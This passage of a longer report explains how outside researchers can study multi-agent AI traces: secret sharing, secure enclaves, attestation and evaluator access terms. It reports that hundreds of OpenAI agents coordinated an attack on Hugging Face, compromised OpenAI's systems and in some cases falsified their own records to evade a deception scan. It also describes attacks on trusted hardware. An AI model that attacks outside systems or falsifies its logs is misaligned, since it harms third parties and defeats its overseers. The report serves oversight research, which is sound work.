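If the two businesses use different AI companies, neither company can run this query alone. Wagh and colleagues describe secret sharing, a way to add up separate totals without revealing them. Each company splits its total into three random-looking numbers and sends one to each of three machines. If only the last two digits of a sum count, a total of 12 could become 57, 81 and 74, which add up to 212, and a total of 30 could become 45, 9 and 76, which add up to 130. Each machine adds the two numbers it receives, giving 102, 90 and 150. These add up to 342, so the joint total is 42.

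With only two companies, secret sharing doesn't hide either company's count from the other, because the first can subtract its own 12 from the total to get the second's 30. Preventing this requires more participants or added noise. Secret sharing also only adds up what each company has already counted, so it can't match one company's agent writing data with another company's agent reading it. A program needs records from both companies to do that.

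### What researchers can't see

Like a tally, a query finds only what somebody thought to look for. A broad query can help, such as one listing the 20 most common three-operation sequences that occurred for at least 100 account holders. An unexpected sequence near the top, such as "read shared file, copy figure, report answer", would give researchers an idea for their next query. A strange episode that happened to only three customers wouldn't appear, so somebody would have to come across it while reading traces.

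Mistakes in the code are also harder to notice. For example, a program might find no links between agents through shared files because there are none, or because one log writes file names in capitals and another doesn't, so nothing matches. Someone with the records would quickly see the problem. A remote researcher has to request diagnostic figures alongside the result, such as the share of file reads that the program matched with an earlier write. If that share is near zero in a system where agents often read one another's files, the code is probably wrong.

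Labels from a model cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a model labels 5% of traces as containing a misleading message to another agent. Researchers could have a second model label the same traces and ask how often the two sets of labels match. If the second model also labels 5%, but only 3% of traces are labeled by both, the true rate is between 3% and 7%, provided the labels are correct whenever they match. If both models miss some of the same misleading messages, the rate could be higher.

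To find such blind spots, a person has to read some of the records. With permission, company staff could check 200 labelled traces and 200 unlabelled ones, chosen at random, and release only the tallies. Suppose 150 of the labelled traces really contain a misleading message, and so do 4 of the others. The estimated true rate is then

5% × 150/200 + 95% × 4/200 = 5.65%

With only four cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 9%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the traces the model did not label, and staff would have to read many more of those to reduce it. The outside researchers would still rely on the company's employees to recognise a misleading message.

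## Admitting researchers to a secure environment

Outside researchers who want to judge for themselves whether one agent misled another have to read what the agents wrote. A company can allow this without giving them copies by having them work in a place the records never leave. People call such a place an enclave, but the word has two meanings. In research data centres, an enclave is a secure research environment, a locked room or remote desktop where approved people analyse records they cannot take away. In computing, it is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor where a program can work on data that the machine's operator cannot read. This can hide the records from everyone, including the researchers, while the program runs.

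### The Five Safes

Statistical offices have long let outside researchers study tax, health and census records that are too sensitive to publish. Many of them decide whether access is acceptable with the Five Safes, a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. For agent traces, the questions would be:

- **People:** Do the researchers know how to handle confidential traces, and do they face penalties for misusing them?
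- **Projects:** Is the study a proper use of the traces, and does it need them?
- **Settings:** Can anyone copy traces out, or get in without permission?
- **Data:** How much could a researcher learn about an account holder from the traces themselves?
- **Outputs:** Could a reader of the results learn something confidential?

The office weighs the answers together, because strong controls in one area can make up for weak ones in another. A company that publishes a dataset has no control over people, projects or settings, so it has to make the data harmless. The main attraction of a secure environment for multi-agent research is that the company can rely on those other controls and leave in the exact times, file names and lasting pseudonyms that show how agents interacted.

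A researcher's path through such a centre usually has six steps, shown here for a study of cases like the wholesaler's invoice.

1. The researcher applies, takes a course in handling confidential data and signs an agreement.
2. A panel reviews the project and asks, for example, why tallies or queries would not answer the question.
3. Staff prepare an extract. They keep whole episodes together, replace account holders' names with pseudonyms, and remove passwords and any fields the study does not need.
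4. The researcher analyses the extract on a locked-down computer with no internet access and no way to download or print. The centre logs what the researcher does.
5. The researcher asks to take out certain results, and one or two trained members of staff check them.
6. The researcher publishes from the approved results. The centre keeps the extract and the code for a while so that others can repeat the analysis.

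Keeping records on site also protects them from weaknesses in the visitors' security. In August 2026, METR, the non-profit that took part in Anthropic's pilot, disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it is an obvious target because several AI companies trust it with confidential information.

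Technical controls cannot stop researchers from remembering what they read, such as the bookkeeper's illness or the supplier's prices, so the company has to rely on its choice of people. A consultant who also advises rival suppliers would be a bad choice.

Researchers need a language model to search traces because they are so long, but the ban on internet access prevents them from using an outside commercial model, a problem census researchers seldom have. The company has to either supply a model inside the environment or let researchers install one whose parameters are public.

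### Checking what comes out

Output checkers at statistical offices mostly see tables and regression results, and have well-tested rules for checking them. Multi-agent studies would also produce outputs that are harder to check.

| Proposed output | Main danger | Safer alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table of counts | Small groups, or subtraction from an earlier table | Fewer categories or added noise |
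| Size of the largest cascade | Someone recognises the case | A range, such as "ten or more" |
| Drawing of an interaction graph | Someone recognises a pattern of links | The number of links and typical partners |
| Quotation from a trace | Anything in the text | A paraphrase |
| Detector trained on traces | It may have stored some of them | Its error rates |

A detector may be the most useful of these to other safety researchers, and it is the hardest to check. Some classifiers store some of their training examples by design, and a language model can memorise text, but a checker can't see either by looking at a file of numbers. The company could keep the detector inside and run it for others on request. It could also require differentially private training, which would probably make the detector worse at catching rare events.

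Staff have to spend time checking every result. A checker can carefully review a few tables in an afternoon, but not hundreds of pages of case histories, where any sentence might identify a customer. Researchers therefore have to choose a few cases to describe while they are inside the environment, and write them up with the disclosure rules in mind.

### What a trusted execution environment does

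Encryption protects records while they are stored on a disk or sent between computers. But a program has to decrypt the records to analyse them, and whoever controls the machine can then usually read its memory. In a trusted execution environment, the processor prevents this by blocking all other software, including the operating system, from the protected memory. It also encrypts that memory, so someone who reads the memory chips directly gets only scrambled data.

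The data holder, who may be far away, needs evidence that all this is really happening. The processor supplies it through remote attestation:

1. When the protected area starts, the processor computes a hash of the program in it. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The data holder sends a fresh random number. The processor signs the number and the measurement with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have.
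3. The data holder checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and checks that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out an old recording. It also compares the measurement with that of the program it has inspected.
4. If everything matches, the data holder sends the key that decrypts the records.

If anyone has changed a single line of the program, the measurement is different and the data holder keeps its key.

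Attestation proves that a genuine processor has loaded a particular program, but not that the program's output is harmless. A program that prints every price in every contract has a correct measurement and a valid signature each time it runs. Someone still has to read the code, and the results need minimum thresholds, noise or output checking, as under query-only access.

Attestation also can't show that the company loaded all its records or that they are genuine. It verifies little about interactive work. If the approved program is a notebook in which a researcher types commands, the measurement covers the notebook software but not the commands.

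### Joining two companies' records

For multi-agent research, the best use of this hardware is probably to join records that two companies won't show each other. In one version of the invoice case, agent C works for the supplier and runs on another company's model, so neither company can connect B's mistake with C's answer. Secret sharing can't connect them either. With a trusted execution environment, the two companies could agree on a program that matches messages and file reads across their logs, counts the businesses in which one agent copied another's error, adds noise and outputs one number. Each company would inspect the program, check the attestation and send its own records encrypted. The program could then use all five features of interaction structure, but nobody could read the joined record.

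This works only if both companies have logged the same message and channel identifiers. As with any remote query, the program should report what share of messages it matched, so that researchers don't mistake a failed match for a finding.

Public trials have tested parts of this arrangement. The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran a rehearsal in a secure enclave using GPT-2. In 2025 Google described a system closer to log analysis. Phones send encrypted transcripts from a voice-recording app, a language model inside a trusted execution environment sorts them by topic, and the system releases only differentially private counts. Neither trial had to connect one agent's actions with another's.

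### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken these protections repeatedly. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow used ordinary software to extract data and the keys that sign attestations from protected areas on Intel processors, and Intel issued fixes. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, needs physical access to the server. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that records the data passing between the processor and its memory. The memory encryption they attacked always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted output, so they could recognise repeated values and work out signing keys on Intel and AMD systems.

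A stolen signing key is worse than a single leak because it lets an attacker make an unprotected computer pass attestation, and data holders will then send that computer their decryption keys. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what these products are meant to withstand.

How much this matters depends on who has the machine. If an AI company analyses its own records on its own server, it gains nothing by breaking in. If two AI companies pool their records on a server that belongs to one of them, the owner has both physical access and a motive to break in. The companies would do better to use a machine in a third party's guarded building, and even then to leave out their most valuable secrets.

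### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of outsiders studying interacting agents comes from work done in the company's own offices, the simplest kind of secure environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the three researchers investigated the July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety.

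The watchdogs could read the logs only on OpenAI's premises, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a *New York Times* report reprinted by *The Indian Express*. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for six days in all.

| Visit (2026) | Records | State of the findings afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected traces and part of the message board, then some 200 more traces and the full board | Too unsure about missing records to draw confident conclusions |
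| 5–6 August | The same traces and the full board | Clearer about agents' reasoning and types of message, but not about how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 traces, some of which they already had | Able to follow the large joint projects and say who ran them |

The agents were taking a hacking test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the models were under internal evaluation, so customers' privacy was hardly at stake. Most of the confidential information was OpenAI's own, though the investigators also withheld the names of some outside services that had not been publicly linked to the incident. The case is a good test of whether outsiders can reconstruct what happened among many agents, but not of whether they can do so without exposing users.

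One of the investigators' two main datasets was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, which agents had to split into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post. After reassembling the fragments, Wijk and colleagues counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and they estimate that the full total is over 70,000. Someone with only a count of entries would have overestimated the traffic about seventeenfold.

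The other dataset contained about 1,300 traces, each with the agent's raw reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. A trace showed which messages the agent had read on the board, what it thought of them and what it did next, so the investigators could follow a message from its author to the agents that acted on it.

### Choosing traces by keyword and by channel

OpenAI collected the first 285 or so traces by searching for signs of steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, and for mentions of the board. This seems a sensible way to find the most relevant traces, but it meant the investigators couldn't tell what they were missing.

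On their second visit they found a way to measure how much of the relevant activity was in the set of traces. They drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent look for each message's author among the traces. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the authors of only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then drew a larger sample, with around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them to their authors. OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, allowing for authors the search had missed.

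A random sample of 30% of the agents would include both ends of only about 9% of the links between agents. A keyword search is not random and may pick out agents that are better connected than most. These agents may also be unrepresentative, since a search for signs of intrusion is more likely to find agents that carried out the break-in than those that planned it, supplied tools for it or declined to join.

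For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every trace from the test from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the message board. This is selection by shared channel, without sampling. Traces were included regardless of what an agent did on the board, so they cover bystanders as well as attackers.

The investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages. They found the author and the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, they identified the likely author but not the action, usually because part of the trace was missing. They could not find an author for the remaining message.

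From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the traces record a little over 90% of it. The sample alone does not quite support the first figure, because 99 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share as low as 94.5%. The share of recorded actions could likewise be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The difference from the first set is far too large to be due to chance.

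The test starts from messages, so it does not cover agents that read the board but never wrote on it, or conversations elsewhere. The rule for selecting traces covers these readers, since their traces would normally contain the board's name too. Conversations elsewhere are harder to rule out, but OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through the same internal system, and the investigators' own searches found only a small minority of relevant communication outside that system.

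### What the fuller record changed

With the first set, the investigators weren't sure that a name on the board always belonged to the same agent, and an interaction graph depends on stable identities. Once they could trace nearly every message to its author, they became confident that a name usually belonged to one agent, with occasional mix-ups.

They had also misread the term "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, as a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it referred to two agents, the one that founded the board and a successor with a similar name. The successor was a coordinator that gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that came from it, directly or through other agents.

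A cap on links would conceal a hub like this agent, and node-level differential privacy would hide it by design. Cluster descriptions might have mentioned "phase one" as a topic, which would have repeated the investigators' mistake. Having the messages, their writers' identities and the writers' reasoning together corrected that mistake.

On the third visit, the investigators also found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. They found clear evidence in at least 96 traces, about 7% of the total, and think the real number is somewhat higher because their search missed some cases they already knew about. All the falsified entries they saw were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Even a complete trace is therefore only evidence of what an agent did, and it helps to compare it with records the agent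 couldn't reach.

Cotra told the *Times* that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If the work had ended after two days, as first planned, the public report would have had few firm conclusions.

### How much interaction structure survived

Nearly all of it did, as the table shows.

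| Feature | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links | Authors of nearly all sampled messages, and many of the readers | Links in the missing parts of traces |
| Order | The sequence of steps in each trace | Exact clock times for most actions |
| Shared channels | Almost the whole main board | Some smaller channels |
| Ownership | One owner, OpenAI, and mostly stable agent names | Nothing they needed |
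| Content | Full messages, tool calls and raw reasoning | Fragments, and freedom to quote |

The order of actions was the weakest feature of the data. OpenAI supplied approximate start and end times for each trace but said it didn't have enough time or computing resources to reconstruct when every action happened. The investigators estimated the missing times from points where an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and spaced the other actions evenly between them. If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with nine steps in between, the fifth step would get the time 14:05.

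To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the estimates are least reliable where there are few known times. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, which matched the estimates to within a few minutes.

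Errors of this size don't affect a chart of messages per hour, but they can change which agent appears to have acted first. In one case, three agents seemed to have made a discovery before the agent whose announcement made it popular. The investigators could not tell whether the three had failed to publicise their work or the estimated times were wrong. In the invoice case, C repeated B's figure sixteen seconds after reading it. The order would still be clear, because both actions are in C's own trace. But if two pricing agents reacted to each other within seconds, this method could not establish which acted first.

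The investigators also tried to link each message's author to its readers at scale. For each stretch of an agent's trace, they had a model pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read, and then matched the two lists. This gave around 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board contained, partly because the count included some that agents had tried and failed to post. The method was good enough to sort traffic by project but not to count links exactly.

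### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI set the dates at 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the traces came from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the improvised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it, so the investigators can't rule out late changes to the board, though they think them unlikely.

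The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and how they worked together. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal for investigating such incidents, published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover three subjects in METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its planned remedies.

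The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They could interview OpenAI's researchers, and spoke with nine in some depth. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had shut down and closed to its own researchers as well. They therefore couldn't test whether reading the board caused an agent to join the attack by running the same agent on the same task without the board. Instead, they had to rely on the agents' stated reasoning and the order of events.

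OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI also allowed at most thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The private version had over 100, so the public one paraphrases many of them and marks each paraphrase with curly brackets. Readers can therefore check the investigators' interpretation against an agent's exact words in fewer than a third of the cases.

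Writing the report away from the records also caused errors. The investigators edited drafts at home between visits, and in several footnotes they admit that they could no longer confirm a detail, such as which agent had written a passage or whether it had carried out a plan. A company could easily avoid this by letting researchers return, in person or remotely, to check facts while they write.

### Analysts that can't be trusted

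The investigators could not have read all 1,300 traces themselves in six days. If the average trace had 3 million tokens, the full set would contain nearly 3 billion words, which would take one person about 100 years to read full-time. They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At 3 million tokens per trace, this would have cut the time for one pass through all the traces from over an hour and a half to about ten minutes. The investigators made twelve full passes, each looking for a different behaviour.

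The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left much of the data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the analysts' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they didn't have time to read all the results of some passes, including those on joint projects and team structures.

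A consistent bias is more worrying than random mistakes, and the analysts tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk told the *Times* that they were "very credulous". One analyst described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their analysts lied, but are not confident they would have noticed.

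A partial remedy is to have another developer's model read a sample of the same traces and compare the answers. A company may refuse to send its model's raw reasoning to a competitor's service, but a model with public parameters could run inside the secure environment. Planting a few artificial traces with known misconduct would also show how much the analysts miss. Neither measure would reveal a mistake that all the models share, so people still need time to read some traces in full.

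### Whether the terms undercut independence

Critics charged that OpenAI kept the investigation too narrow and had too much power over the result. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where one of the investigators works, told the *Times* that the work covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems is better evidence of how serious the incident was. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited the same *Times* report to suggest that the company might have limited an independent audit.

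Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted in Common Dreams, observe that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testimony. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects the argument that trade secrets make full access impossible. She told the *Times* that outside assessors already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, and that those industries care about their intellectual property too.

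The investigators had anticipated some of this in their report. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They state at the start of the report that, except where the text says so, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. They describe OpenAI as forthcoming and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

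The record supports both sides in part. OpenAI had the right to redact, but the report still revealed that some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been working together. OpenAI first provided only a partial selection of traces. In early August the investigators offered to go ahead with the data they had if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted, saying that a fuller set would take substantially longer. It provided the larger set only after the tracing test had shown how much was missing. Outside researchers have a much stronger case for requesting more data when they can measure what is missing.

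The test can't detect everything a company might hold back. If OpenAI had removed both a message from the board and its author's trace from the dataset, no unexplained message would have remained. But other agents' traces would still contain their replies to it. Researchers could therefore also pick random messages from the traces of agents that had read them and look for those messages on the board. Hiding an event from both tests would mean altering the trace of every agent that had seen it. Linked records are harder to censor unnoticed than separate conversations, which is another reason to keep the links.

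No such test can widen the range of dates or questions studied, and the critics' objection on this point is well founded. In a statistical office, the staff who check outputs have no stake in the findings. But OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the period, supplied the data and decided which non-public facts could appear. The investigators are open about their incentives, which helps readers judge the report but doesn't remove the incentives.

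Later arrangements gave outsiders more time but left the company with about as much control as before. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks in the autumn testing how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. They had evidently kept their access despite the unflattering report in August. In November OpenAI announced assessments by four research labs, including METR and Apollo Research. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which employees Apollo's assessors speak to. METR had asked in October for access close to that of an employee studying the same questions, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it was offering less than METR had proposed.

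## Agreeing the terms and combining the methods in one study

OpenAI shaped the July investigation mostly through its terms: the dates, the questions and the right to redact. Any agreement to share interaction records must settle who selects the researchers, who sets the question, what the company may redact, who may publish, who pays, and who checks that both sides keep to it. AI companies and evaluators argued over most of these points in the autumn of 2026.

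### What Anthropic has agreed to

Anthropic has made two kinds of agreement with outsiders. Its usage-data pilot let research groups study customers' conversations through cluster descriptions and tallies. Since October 2026 the company has had embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Evaluators therefore see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Reuters reports that the company is developing three tiers of access. The table compares these tiers with the pilot.

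| | Usage-data pilot | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has it | Stanford, Oxford and METR groups | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Nobody named yet | METR |
| What they see | Cluster descriptions and tallies | Material for one narrow investigation | More information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see |
| Approval to publish | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
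| Redactions | On four agreed grounds, with reasons | Part of the approval | Evaluators may dispute them publicly | Evaluators may dispute them publicly |

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. An earlier report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists customer data as subject to redaction, which would mean that METR could read it but not publish it. An agreement should state whether researchers are barred from reading data or only from publishing it, because they can still draw conclusions from records they can read but not quote.

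OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, and that their first assessments concern training and internal use. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

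These arrangements leave out most of the multi-agent activity in production data. The pilot covered customers' conversations but removed the links between them. Embedded evaluators may be able to follow a company's own agents in detail, but under its terms at Anthropic, METR could not examine two customers' agents that interact through a shared file. Nobody has yet announced an agreement that would allow a study of those agents.

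### Selection, questions, money and compliance

Anthropic chose the pilot's groups because they had expertise it lacked and because it trusted them to cope with the problems of a first attempt. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) invites other researchers to register their interest through a public form, which widens the pool, but Anthropic still makes the choice. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories when it appeared, asks companies to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with staff. A company gains less from picking one sympathetic evaluator if others see the same records.

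In the pilot, the groups set their own questions. Embedded evaluators may instead try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes. Apollo, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz reports that one of the four claims the team is examining is that models have not attempted this during internal use. A definite claim is a good target for research because it can turn out to be false. But a company can keep a subject out of the study by claiming nothing about it, so evaluators should be able to add claims of their own.

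Funding is harder to separate from influence. Anthropic paid for all the pilot's runs on Claude data, which is difficult to avoid when the records can't leave its servers. Paying the researchers would create a stronger conflict of interest. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it access and tokens. It can afford this because donors support it. In August it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, an amount few university groups could raise.

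Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, a consultancy, takes the opposite approach. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Claude. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The evaluators' letter would exclude any organisation that does other significant business with the company it evaluates, and joint investment on this scale is at least uncomfortably close to that.

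Most compliance checks apply to the researchers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some that METR applies to itself. It sends logs from most of its platforms to a central monitoring system, escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, and has its security tested and audited at least once a year. Companies want more. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. An observer might deter leaks, but would also learn which leads the team was following and which employees had talked to it. METR proposed in October that companies allow private interviews with staff.

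Fewer checks apply to the company. In the pilot, Anthropic published the exact outputs the groups received, so anyone can check the groups' conclusions against them, but not whether the outputs match the conversations. An agreement could also require a log of every data request, with its date and the company's answer, and let the researchers publish the log at the end. The log would show delays and refusals even if the final report had no redactions.

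### The argument over publication

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

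The companies worry most that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, since an evaluator who has spent months inside one company will still remember its methods when starting work at the next. Technology firms routinely stop contractors from sharing confidential information. A company can correct a mistaken redaction later, but not the publication of a secret. Anthropic also reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to the work, while those firms learn how its models operate.

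Evaluators reply that a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, a description of how a company rewards its models in training could help a competitor but also explain why agents cheat. If the company alone decides what is confidential, it can remove the explanation and leave the report's conclusion unsupported. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a report without being asked. METR and Redwood acknowledged a version of this pressure in their report on the July incident.

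Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic says the account does not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has previously worked with control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI says it is not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The claims about the talks rest on unnamed sources, but the terms Anthropic announced a week later support some of them, since evaluators in the first tier need approval to publish. Approval is easier to justify for a trial period than as a permanent condition. For SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, Anthropic has said only that it will consider wider rights after the review.

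### Redacting secrets without hiding findings

A company can protect most secrets by listing in advance the kinds of information it may remove. The pilot's agreements limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Research accuracy is the least comfortable ground because it concerns correctness rather than secrecy. Anthropic used it to request corrections to descriptions of its tool. In a less friendly relationship, a company could use the same right to treat a disagreement as an error. Letting the company publish a reply instead would be safer.

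For agent records, the list might include customers' identities, passwords, steps for evading a safeguard, and quotations from raw reasoning beyond an agreed length. It should not include the number of agents, the order of events or the direction of messages. In the invoice case, a report can omit the supplier's name and the price and still state that C read B's figure sixteen seconds before repeating it.

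METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how an evaluator can judge redactions for readers who can't see them. METR read the full report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version, and applied four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
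- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing.
- **Materiality:** whether any removed passage bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had marked four of the passages as intellectual property. METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth passage for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

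These criteria apply only to redacted text. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and METR withdrew or softened several objections as a result. The review marks those places, but readers can't check the answers. METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public report. Parties who agree to count redactions should therefore also agree that evaluators will list conclusions that depend on unpublished evidence.

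A summary statement can replace a removed passage, but how much it tells readers depends on who writes it. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2. The evaluator should write such summaries, and a broad range such as "between 1.5 and 2.5" would usually protect the details.

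METR can publicly dispute a redaction as unjustified without revealing what the company removed. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are similar, as Mowshowitz describes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a merely unfavourable finding, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

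Such rights warn readers about a dispute but do not settle it, because nobody independent of both sides has read the missing text. A case in the British parliament shows how hard it is to add such a reader afterwards. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's October report on how AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic declined, saying that publication could help other developers work faster. In a letter of 4 December, Byrne (2026) replied that this did not prevent Anthropic from sharing a copy confidentially, and asked for one by 11 December. An agreement could avoid the problem by naming at the start a referee, acceptable to both sides, to read both versions and rule on the dispute within a fixed time.

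### A legal right to data

Voluntary access lasts only as long as the company wants it. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on large online services, takes a different approach. Article 40 gives researchers a route to data that a company has not offered:

1. Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and explain why they need it.
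2. If they qualify, the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base sends the company a reasoned request.
3. The company has 15 days to ask for a change. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
4. The coordinator decides on the change within another 15 days.
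5. The researchers receive the data, in a secure environment if necessary, and must publish their results free of charge.

The company therefore chooses neither the researchers nor the question. It can cite trade secrets to ask for a different form of access, but the regulator decides. The research must help to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or to judge what the company has done about them. Detailed rules for the procedure took effect in October 2025.

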